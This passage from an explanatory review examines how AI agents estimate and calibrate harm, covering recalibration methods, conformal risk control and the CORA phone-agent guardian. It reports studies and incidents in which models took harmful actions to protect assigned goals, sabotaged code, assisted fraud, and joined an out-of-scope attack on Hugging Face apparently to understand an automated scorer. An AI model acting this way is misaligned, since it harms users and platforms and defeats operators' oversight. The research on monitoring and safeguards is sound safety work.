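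Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) ran the closest experiment to these tests in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They varied the stakes and the available information separately, but didn't state probabilities or cost ratios. They used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 2024.

Jaipersaud and Creager paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model could achieve its assigned goal only by causing the harm. They had already asked the model which goal in every pair of goals would be worse to lose, and which harm in every pair of harms was more severe. They used the answers to place the goals on one scale and the harms on another. The order broadly matched the intended stakes, which ranged from short delays to 100 deaths.

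The scales for goal importance and harm severity together explained 56% of the variation in the model's choices on conflicts not used to fit the rule. Goal importance alone explained 23%, and harm severity alone explained 30%. The model's choices therefore changed fairly predictably with the stakes, as one would expect of a system that weighs a goal against a harm.

The prompts named the harm and stated that the action would cause it, so the model didn't need to predict it. When the model picked an option and then made a tool call, it still took the harmful action nearly every time in 135 of the 252 conflicts, but almost never in 62. Because the model also ranked the harms sensibly, a wrong harm estimate explains these results poorly. They fit better with the model giving too much weight to its assigned goal, although it had only two options and may have treated the question as an exercise.

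Other results are harder to explain by either wrong estimates or different values. The researchers wrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios that contained all the relevant facts. The model chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when it had to respond with a tool call. The facts and stakes were the same, so the format of the reply had a large effect. Perhaps a tool call makes the model focus on completing the task, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

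Finally, they turned the same 94 conflicts into a simulated mailbox and varied how much the model had to work out:

| What the model receives | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| The relevant messages, and a statement that only the harmful action will preserve the goal | 45.3% |
| The relevant messages only | 25.4% |
| A mailbox it has to search | 2.8% |

The model in the last row did less harm mainly because it usually didn't get as far as making the choice, not because it showed good judgment. In 84% of those runs, it neither took the harmful action nor refused it, and only about 13% ended in a refusal. A more capable agent would presumably find the messages, and its rate of harmful action might then be closer to those in the other rows.

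*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models that also took harmful actions in simulations. They sabotaged code, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers. People who knew exactly what happened could still disagree about whether coaching the whistleblowers was misbehavior.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reports that OpenAI's agents seem to have wanted mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, and that they joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. This doesn't rule out a wrong harm estimate as a contributing cause, because an agent can know that an action is out of bounds without knowing how much damage it will do. The Decoder reports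 that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents of this kind. Investigators could also replay parts of a run with the likely damage stated explicitly and see whether the agents still go ahead.

### Failures that follow no pattern

Both explanations assume that a system's harm estimate and cost ratio are fairly stable. If an agent given exactly the same inputs deletes a folder in some runs and asks first in others, no fixed pair of numbers can account for its behavior.

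Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much of models' error is inconsistent in this way. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic. They split the error into bias, which is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose an agent should ask before deleting a folder, but deletes it without asking in 6 of 10 identical runs. If asking scores 1 and deleting scores 0, the average squared error is 0.6, the bias squared is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the variance is 0.24. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.24 / 0.6 = 40%. An agent that deletes the folder without asking every time has an error-incoherence of zero.

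The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that made the models reason for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were still more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

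Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In a yes-or-no case like the folder, error-incoherence equals one minus the error rate, so an agent that goes wrong in only 1 of 10 runs scores 90% simply because it is usually right. A high figure for a reliable system is therefore not necessarily alarming. This effect can't explain the main result, since incoherence was highest on the questions that models got wrong most often.

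The study weakens the case for value disagreement as a general explanation, because a model with stable but different values should fail in the same direction each time. It adds little support for wrong harm estimates as the explanation. Its method classes both a consistently wrong harm estimate and a wrong goal as bias, and can't separate them. Some harm models do make consistent errors. When Yadav gave the moderation model the same comment five times, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.009, so its overconfidence was almost entirely consistent.

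Variance could also come from the harm estimate, if an agent gives the same deletion a 0.5% risk of harm in one run and a 3% risk in the next. Averaging would then help. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't average actions, because it can't undo them and start again, but it could average several estimates of the harm before it acts.

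The study used tasks with known answers and, by its own account, without badly specified goals. It predicts that if developers do train a model on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) objects that the framework also overlooks models whose outputs are consistent but have gradually drifted away from the facts. On a benchmark with correct answers, such errors would show up as bias, so the objection applies mainly to uses where nobody has the answers, including many decisions about harm. Kinne has a commercial interest in the issue, as the founder of a company with a method for detecting such drift.

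### When people disagree about AI

People, unlike most AI systems, explain their positions at length, which makes it easier to see whether they disagree about predictions or about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. The study used three language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind each. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on three topics and identified the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

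| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional (what a term means) | 4.0% | under 1% | 10.4% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts make up 66% of the root disagreements about existential risk and 86% of those about jobs. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

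Values and definitions account for 40% of the root disagreements about companionship, compared with 15% for existential risk and about 7% for jobs. When Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, she and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagreed about whether relief from an artificial partner is as good as human contact, not about whether the relief is real. Even on this topic, causal beliefs and forecasts account for more than half of the root disagreements.

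The companionship result is also the least certain. Speakers on that topic talk more about values overall, so Koçak and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the disagreements with its share of all premises. Values and definitions were somewhat overrepresented among the disagreements, but neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was only 255 pairs of arguments, compared with 7,477 for existential risk.

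Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make value disagreements look rarer than they are. The language models also inferred unstated values, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises they recorded were implicit. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later step that sorted disagreements by type. A separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they disagreed about AI risk mainly over causes and forecasts.

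All of this concerns people's arguments about AI rather than the behavior of AI systems. No system uses a guest's forecast of mass unemployment as a harm estimate when it acts. Counting disagreements also doesn't measure their importance, because one disagreement over values could matter more to a speaker's conclusion than five over causes.

### Values inside the labels

The main objection to separating wrong estimates from different values is that somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can measure an error. Any "error" is then partly a disagreement with the people who chose the definition or labeled the data.

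Yadav's figures illustrate how serious this can be. A platform that wants to protect its most sensitive readers might count a comment as toxic if at least one of five raters flags it. If 49% of people would flag a comment, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.51⁵, or about 97%, so a score of 0.97 would be almost exactly right. If the standard were instead the share of raters who flag the comment, the same score would overstate the odds 34-fold, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion of the comment had changed.

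But the same rule makes other scores wrong, so some scores will be wrong whichever rule the platform adopts. If 24% of people would flag a comment, at least one of five raters will flag it about 75% of the time, which makes the model's score of 0.5 too low under this rule.

The choice between these rules also does not affect how well the model ranks comments, because a comment that more people would flag is more likely to count as toxic under both. A simple classifier trained on the same collection ranked comments much better than the model did, so better predictions were possible without changing what counted as toxic.

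Systems also differ when they are tested against the same labels. Yadav compared several on 435 comments and found expected calibration errors from 0.09 for Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, to 0.43 for Llama Guard 3. This range exaggerates the differences in predictive skill because Perspective was trained on comments from the same collection, while Llama Guard 3 applied its own list of prohibited content. Some of Llama Guard 3's apparent errors may therefore come from a different definition of harm. Two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma are more comparable because they have the same developer and both judge whether text breaks a written policy. The smaller model had an error of 0.24 and the larger 0.17, even though the smaller model ranked the comments slightly better.

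The objection is weaker where people largely agree on what harm is. The Uber car in Tempe predicted that a pedestrian would not enter its lane, and no reasonable definition of harm would make that prediction correct. The objection is stronger for insults, political speech and AI companions, where changing the definition can remove an error or create one. In those cases, developers would need to repeat the comparison under several defensible definitions and check whether correcting the estimates still changes more decisions than changing the definition.

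## Correcting harm probabilities

A developer who knows how past cases turned out can correct a harm model's probabilities without retraining the model. The usual methods adjust each estimate using a rule fitted to cases outside the model's training data. They need only the estimates and the outcomes, so they work even if nobody can inspect the model.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic methods

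Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds of harm, also called its logit, by a single number T, the temperature:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)),

where z is the original logit and q is the corrected probability. A temperature above 1 pulls estimates toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out cases.

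Suppose a model gives a deletion a logit of −6, which is a harm probability of 0.0025. Dividing by a temperature of 2 changes the logit to −3 and the probability to 0.047. A system that asks first when the probability exceeds 0.5 deletes the files with or without this correction. If the threshold is 0.01, the correction makes the system ask first instead of deleting the files. The developer could have produced the same actions by leaving the estimates alone and lowering the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.0001, because a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds.

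Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made it popular in machine learning. In one of its experiments, a single temperature reduced an image classifier's expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

No temperature can change an estimate of 50%, because its logit is zero. The moderation model that Yadav tested gave a score of 0.5 to comments that about 24% of raters called toxic, so temperature scaling could not have corrected that error. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts the logit:

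q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))).

With a = 0.32 and b = −1.15, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.24, and a score of 0.97 becomes 0.49, the average rater fraction for those comments. The same curve turns a score of 0.0025 into 0.044, although both points used to fit it are far from that score. If the held-out data contain few low estimates, the correction for low estimates is mostly extrapolation.

The shift also matters if developers gave harmful cases extra weight in training, because the weighting adds a constant to the logits. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, found that temperature scaling failed on tree-based models trained with such weights. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models.

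Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher estimate never means a lower risk. It sorts the held-out cases by estimate and merges neighbors whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose five groups of 100 deletions, ordered from the lowest estimates to the highest, contain 0, 3, 1, 6 and 20 harmful deletions. The 3 and the 1 are out of order, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 4 / 200 = 2%. The corrected estimates are 0%, 2%, 2%, 6% and 20%. In practice, the method starts from individual cases instead of groups.

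This flexibility requires more data, and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that isotonic regression can overfit a small calibration set. In the example, the 0% estimate comes from only 100 deletions, but a system that relied on it would delete every folder in that group, regardless of the system's threshold.

Temperature scaling can fail in a similar way. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the answer the model considers more likely is correct in every calibration case, the fit keeps improving as T approaches zero. If a developer calibrated on 500 deletions that were all harmless and all had harm estimates below 50%, the best-fitting temperature would reduce all those estimates to zero. One remedy they suggest is keeping T at or above 1, so that the correction can never make the model more confident.

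*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Platt scaling on the logits and two closely related methods worked best for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that sort estimates into bins often reduced expected calibration error but worsened the Brier score, which measures the overall quality of the predictions. The benefit of correction depended on the model. With image classifiers, the uncorrected estimates beat fewer than a fifth of the alternatives on average, but with older models for tabular data they beat about half. The benchmark didn't include language models, so its rankings may not apply to guard models.

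### Why recalibration adds no knowledge

All these methods calculate the new estimate from the old one alone. If a model gives two folders a 0.3% chance of harm, they get the same corrected estimate, even if only one has a backup. This is why recalibration can't reduce the refinement loss in the Brier score, as Berta and colleagues note.

Temperature scaling keeps cases in the same order, and so does Platt scaling as long as its slope a is positive. Isotonic regression can give neighboring cases the same probability but can't reverse their order, so none of the three methods can fix a bad ranking.

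Recalibration also can't reveal a harm for which the model has no category, or supply a fact that the model lacks. In the PocketOS case, a developer with records of earlier volume deletions could have raised the agent's estimate of harm for every volume deletion, which might have made it ask first. But the agent still wouldn't have known which volumes the live service used.

### Harms too rare to count

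If a harm has never occurred in testing, its observed frequency is zero, but its true rate may not be. Suppose each trial independently causes harm with probability p. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the p for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3 / n. The lowest group in the isotonic example had no harm in 100 deletions, so its true rate could be as high as 3%, three times the file-deleting agent's threshold.

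Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a harm. If one harm occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause at least one harm in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time. Showing that a rate is below one in a million, the lowest rate that Anthropic's constitution mentions, would take three million trials without a harm. The trials must also resemble real use, because 3,000 deletions of scratch files reveal little about the risk of deleting databases.

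Rare harms can still matter at this scale. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight language models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

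Sampling 10,000 replies for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws the replies from a model that misbehaves more often. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. A second language model judged which of the unsafe version's replies were harmful, and each harmful one counted in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

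estimate = (1 / k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x).

Here k is the number of sampled replies, and h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original model is a thousandth as likely to produce each of them. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If 500 replies were sampled directly from the original model, there would be only a 5% chance of getting any harmful ones.

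The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also showed that these probabilities can depend heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, but estimates for a sample of the paraphrases predicted the highest probability among the rest fairly well.

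These figures measure how often the judge calls a reply harmful. If a judge mislabels 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, a model that gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 will seem to do so about 11 times as often as it does, however many samples the researchers take. The estimate can also be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original model can produce. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers didn't test it on reasoning models or multi-turn conversations.

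### When the base rate changes

The standard methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. One common way for this to fail is a change in the base rate, the overall share of cases that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm for a case with features x are

P(harm | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | harm) / P(x | safe)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the base rate. If harmful cases look the same as before and so do safe ones, the first bracket doesn't change. Dividing the new odds by the old ones cancels it, which leaves

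new odds = old odds × r, where r = [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Suppose a developer calibrates a model on data in which 10% of actions are harmful, then uses it where only 1% are. The correction factor r is (1/99) / (1/9), or 1/11. An estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by r gives odds of 1 to 209, or 0.48%. If the system interrupts the user whenever the estimate exceeds 1%, it would interrupt here only without the correction. Skipping the correction has the same effect as multiplying the system's cost ratio by 11.

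The operator has to know the new base rate to apply the correction. If that rate is 1%, a random audit of 1,000 actions would leave r uncertain by about 30%. The formula also stops working if the harmful cases themselves change, for instance when attackers adopt a new method that the model rates as safe.

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested whether calibration carries over from one AI agent to another. The predictors in the audit monitor a coding agent's run and stop it early once they assign a probability of at least 95% to either success or failure. Cao tested them on each of ten agents after training them on the other nine, using 4,989 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The predictors don't estimate harm, but a monitor that stops an agent when it predicts damage could also have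 difficulty with a new agent.

On average, the predictors' confidence was 1.9 percentage points too high when they predicted success and 10.6 points too high when they predicted failure. Correcting for each agent's actual success rate, which an operator wouldn't know in advance, reduced these gaps to 1.7 and 4.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement in failure predictions came from Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded in every test run, so all 25 predictions that it would fail were wrong. Without those 25, the gap for failure predictions was between 4 and 5 points both before and after the correction.

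The base-rate correction left some large errors. When the predictor stopped GPT-5-mini runs because it expected them to succeed, its average confidence was 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. The correction reduced this gap from 18.6 to 14.2 points. For predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, the gap fell only from 11.1 to 10.5 points, though there were just 41 of these predictions. Both errors persisted when Cao varied the training agents, the tasks and the confidence threshold.

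Most agents differed much less. Cao also used a single predictor to score two new agents at a time, and the typical difference between their calibration gaps was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 for failure. Both were below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a general problem. A second benchmark didn't confirm the two large errors, as the predictor was never confident enough there to predict success for GPT-5-mini. The audit supports checking calibration separately for each new agent, because a small average error can hide a large one, but it doesn't show that transfer usually fails.

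### Calibrating for the decision

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an operator with one fixed threshold can use a model calibrated only at that threshold, provided that the model puts the other cases on the correct side of it. If the base rate or the consequences of errors change, calibration over a wider range lets the operator work out how to move the threshold.

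This suggests weighting each error by the loss it causes. With a threshold of 1%, the smallest gap in the invented harm model from the first section would get all the weight, because only that gap leads to wrong decisions. The total loss from it equals that of 1,600 needless interruptions. If the operator isn't sure of the threshold, each error's weight can be proportional to the chance that the threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability.

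In *Calibrating Where It Matters*, McKenna and Carse (2024) tried a simple version of this with classifiers that detect skin cancer. A missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, so any sensible threshold is below 50%. They therefore fitted the temperature using only images with estimates below 50%. For one classifier, this reduced the calibration error in that range from 0.0264 to 0.0058, while ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 0.0080. Above 50%, the error was 0.0287, about twice as high as with ordinary temperature scaling. The improvement for the other classifier was much smaller.

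Focusing on a narrower range leaves less data. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) recalibrated models using cases near the threshold, and widened the range until it held at least 50 cases with the outcome and 50 without. If only 1% of the cases near a threshold are harmful, finding 50 harmful ones would require about 5,000 cases.

Gorgels and colleagues also trained models directly for the decision, using a measure from medicine called net benefit:

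net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t).

Here TP is the number of harmful cases the system blocks, FP is the number of harmless cases it blocks, N is the total number of cases, and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, a needless block counts 1/99 as much as a prevented harm. Net benefit changes only when an estimate crosses the threshold, so a training algorithm has no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore replaced the sudden change with a smooth curve.

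They compared this with ordinary training on 44 datasets. Training for the decision raised the average net benefit of logistic regression, a simple model, from 0.567 to 0.577 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this gain could be due to chance. The more flexible XGBoost reached 0.675 with ordinary training, and training for the decision didn't improve it. Recalibrating XGBoost near the threshold reduced its net benefit to 0.654 with temperature scaling and 0.630 with Platt scaling. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost therefore helped more than training for the decision. The thresholds in these tests were around 5% or higher, so the results may not apply to a harm threshold of 1%.

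Training for the decision may work better when the stakes differ from case to case. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) fine-tuned a model on financial transactions, where the cost of an error depends on the amount of money, and found a reliable gain. The gain persisted when the true cost of a false alarm was anywhere from a quarter to eight times the value used in training. An agent's deletions also vary greatly in severity, so they may be more like transactions than medical decisions with one fixed threshold.

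Developers also need to measure calibration on the cases that reach the decision. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani and Joshi (2026) studied ranking systems in which later stages filter and reorder the cases a model has scored. Scores that were calibrated when the model produced them could be miscalibrated by the time the system used them, because selection favored some errors over others. In a live test at Microsoft's advertising business, their correction reduced calibration error at the point of decision by 60–80%.

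*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) shows that when an agent carries out every action with an estimated harm probability below its threshold, the harm rate among those actions equals their average estimate plus their average calibration error. In the invented harm model, that is 0.5% + 2.5% = 3%. A threshold of 1% would keep this rate at or below 1% if the estimates were perfectly calibrated, but the threshold alone doesn't guarantee any limit when they are miscalibrated.

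## Setting an action threshold with a statistical guarantee

An operator can limit how often a system does harm without relying on calibrated probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method that chooses the action threshold from the outcomes of past actions. The operator sets the highest rate of harmful actions they will tolerate, and the method keeps the average rate at or below that limit. This holds however inaccurate the harm estimates are, as long as future actions come from the same mix as the past ones.

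### Choosing the threshold

The operator needs n past actions with known outcomes that played no part in training the harm model, and the harm model scores each one. For any threshold, k is the number of harmful actions with scores at or below it, which the system would have let through. The operator chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk budget.

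With 499 past actions and a budget of 1%, (k + 1) / 500 must be at most 0.01, so the threshold can let through at most 4 harmful actions. If 25 of the 499 were harmful and their five lowest scores were 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.26, the threshold can go up to just below 0.26. With 99 past actions, the threshold can't let through any harmful actions. With fewer than 99, even k = 0 gives more than 1%, so the system has to block everything.

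To see why this works, suppose somebody knew the outcomes of all 500 actions, the 499 plus the next one, and chose the loosest threshold that let through at most 5 harmful actions. If the next action is equally likely to be any of the 500, the chance that it is one of the harmful actions let through is at most 5/500, or 1%. The operator doesn't know the next outcome, so the formula adds 1 to k as if the next action were harmful and got through. The resulting threshold is never looser than the one chosen with full knowledge, so the 1% limit still holds.

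The method uses the scores only to rank actions. Recalibrating the scores without changing the ranking would change the threshold's value but not the system's actions. If the harm model ranks actions badly, the system can still stay within the budget, but it will block more harmless actions.

The method can also be slightly too strict. *Conformal Risk Control* gives examples in which the true rate is below the budget by almost 2 / (n + 1), or 0.4 percentage points with 499 actions. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind.

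### What the guarantee covers

The proof assumes that past and future actions are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. A software update or a new kind of attack can break this assumption. Calibrating on many steps from a few sessions can also break it, because steps in the same session usually depend on each other. The operator must also know what would have happened after actions that an earlier safeguard blocked, which is difficult because no one observed those outcomes (censored feedback).

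*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future actions. An unlucky set of 499 actions can therefore give a threshold that is too loose. If the actions are independent and no scores tie, a threshold that lets through 4 harmful actions has about a 44% chance of a true rate above 1%, and about a 3% chance of one above 2%. To be 95% sure that the threshold meets the budget, an operator can let through only 1 of the 499.

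The budget is also a fraction of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the system blocks. If the system executes only 20% of proposed actions, a 1% budget allows up to 0.01 / 0.20 = 5% of the executed actions to be harmful. Suppose 5% of proposed actions are harmful and the scores are useless. A system that blocks 80% of actions at random meets the 1% budget, but its executed actions are harmful as often as they would be with no safeguard.

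When harm is rare, the budget may not restrict the system. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a 1% budget usually allows every action, even one that is 40% likely to erase a database. A budget therefore can't replace the threshold from the first section, which compares each action's expected harm with the downside of interrupting.

### CORA

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone. Before each tap, swipe or text entry, a model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives a risk score from 0 to 1. CORA compares this score with a threshold chosen by conformal risk control. It does not treat the score as a probability, which would be distorted because training gave extra weight to harmful steps.

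If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the danger and chooses a response. It can abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or tell the agent to reconsider. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted evidence, so a malicious pop-up can't replace the goal.

To test CORA, Feng and colleagues built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks and 150 normal ones. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps and are split equally among requests for harmful behavior, malicious instructions on the screen, and ordinary requests where the agent might make a dangerous mistake. In one task, the user asks the agent to share a document of passwords through a link that anyone can edit, and CORA aborts. In another, the agent reaches a one-tap purchase button, and CORA asks the user first.

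The results for the harmful tasks were:

| System | Steps executed | Harmful steps executed, as a share of all steps | Harmful share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37.5% | 0.40% | 0.34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 0.84% | 0.58% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 54.6% | 5.73% | 11.82% |
| AutoGLM | 44.4% | 3.58% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with a language model as critic | 46.5% | 4.30% | 7.97% |
| CORA | 79.8% | 4.37% | 5.34% |

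The paper's "goal achievement rate" is the share of steps executed, so it doesn't measure whether the agent completed the task. CORA executed far more steps than AutoGLM alone. A slightly smaller share of its executed steps were harmful, but its harmful executed steps made up a larger share of all steps. Harmful executed steps can't make up a smaller share of executed steps than of all steps, yet they do in the figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparisons between systems are unreliable.

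CORA achieved an F1 score of 85.3% at choosing the right response to a harmful step, compared with 57.1% for the next best system. The Diagnostician stepped in on only 0.42% of steps in normal tasks, compared with 19.2% in harmful tasks. On MobileRisk, a benchmark from other researchers, CORA caught 76.5% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 53.9% of the safe ones. AutoGLM completed 6 of 20 ordinary phone tasks on its own and 8 with CORA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

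Feng and colleagues kept Phone-Harm separate from the training and calibration data, so it is a good test of how CORA handles unfamiliar tasks, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it. A better test of the guarantee used 1,075 held-out steps and a budget of 5%. At the chosen threshold of 0.952, the Guardian let through 90.0% of the steps. Harmful steps that got through made up 2.42% of all 1,075 steps, well within the budget. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 also kept this rate within the budget, at 0.56–1.86%, but blocked slightly more steps.

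With the Diagnostician included, the rate at the same threshold was 5.67%, which is over the budget. The share of executed steps also rose, to 93.3%, so the Diagnostician probably allowed some of the steps that the Guardian had stopped. The formula accounts only for harmful steps with scores below the threshold. If a second model or a hurried user can approve steps with higher scores, the operator has to calibrate the whole process, including those approvals.

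### When some blocking is unavoidable

If an agent proposes too many harmful actions, no threshold can meet a strict target without blocking some of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. Let μ be the base risk, which is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, and let p be the share that the system executes. If at most a share α of the executed actions may be harmful, they account for at most α × p of the base risk. The blocked actions account for at most 1 − p, which would mean that all of them were harmful. Therefore

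μ ≤ α × p + (1 − p), so 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If 5% of proposed actions are harmful and the target is at most 1% of executed actions, the system must block at least (0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 4%, of proposed actions. Out of 1,000 proposed actions, 50 of them harmful, it would block about 40, all harmful, and execute the other 960, including about 10 harmful ones. Only a harm model that ranks actions almost perfectly by risk could block so few. If the scores contain no information, 5% of executed actions are harmful at any threshold, so the system can meet the target only by blocking everything.

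Kotte tested language models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, and measured wrong answers instead of harmful actions. On one set of questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have to withhold at least 78% of their answers to meet a 10% target. The minimum is lower for more accurate models. On a name-extraction dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters was wrong 42% of the time and would have to withhold at least 35.6% of its outputs, while one with 72 billion was wrong 24% of the time and would have to withhold at least 15.6%.

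### When new cases differ from the old ones

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows how badly a guarantee can fail under distribution shift. It studies conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and limits how often the true label is missing from the set. This is a special case of conformal risk control in which the loss is a missing label. Six language models classified network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack, and the target was for the true label to be missing from at most 10% of the sets.

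Li then used each model and its threshold on traffic from a different dataset. In each of the 12 tests, none of the 2,000 sets contained the true label. In one direction of transfer, two models still ranked the correct label first in 77–78% of cases, but the probability they gave it was too low for it to be included. Another model's threshold for including a label was 98.8%, but it never gave a true label a probability above 86.6%.

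Most of these failures would be easy to notice, because 96–100% of the sets were empty. An agent that stopped whenever it got an empty set would have done almost nothing, so it would have been of little use but unlikely to let an attack through. Confident errors are more dangerous. In one test, about 4% of the sets were not empty, and all of those contained only wrong labels.

Kotte found a similar loss of control when a threshold from one dataset was applied to another. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't help. At every adjustment speed tested, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The base risk in the new datasets was 40–84%, so meeting the target would have required withholding a large share of the answers in any case.

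A monitor that was told whether each answer was correct, including the answers it withheld, stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. Kotte proves that feedback on released answers alone isn't enough if the data can change arbitrarily. A system can't learn that a new kind of case is dangerous until it has released some answers to such cases, and by then it may have exceeded the target.

If the operator can put an upper bound on how much the data will change, a weaker guarantee still holds. The harm rate can exceed the budget by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old distribution and its probability under the new one. If that distance is 5 percentage points, a 1% budget guarantees a harm rate of at most 6%. An operator who can't estimate the distance has to recalibrate on new cases or choose actions that are acceptable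 under several rival harm models.

### Separate budgets for different arguments

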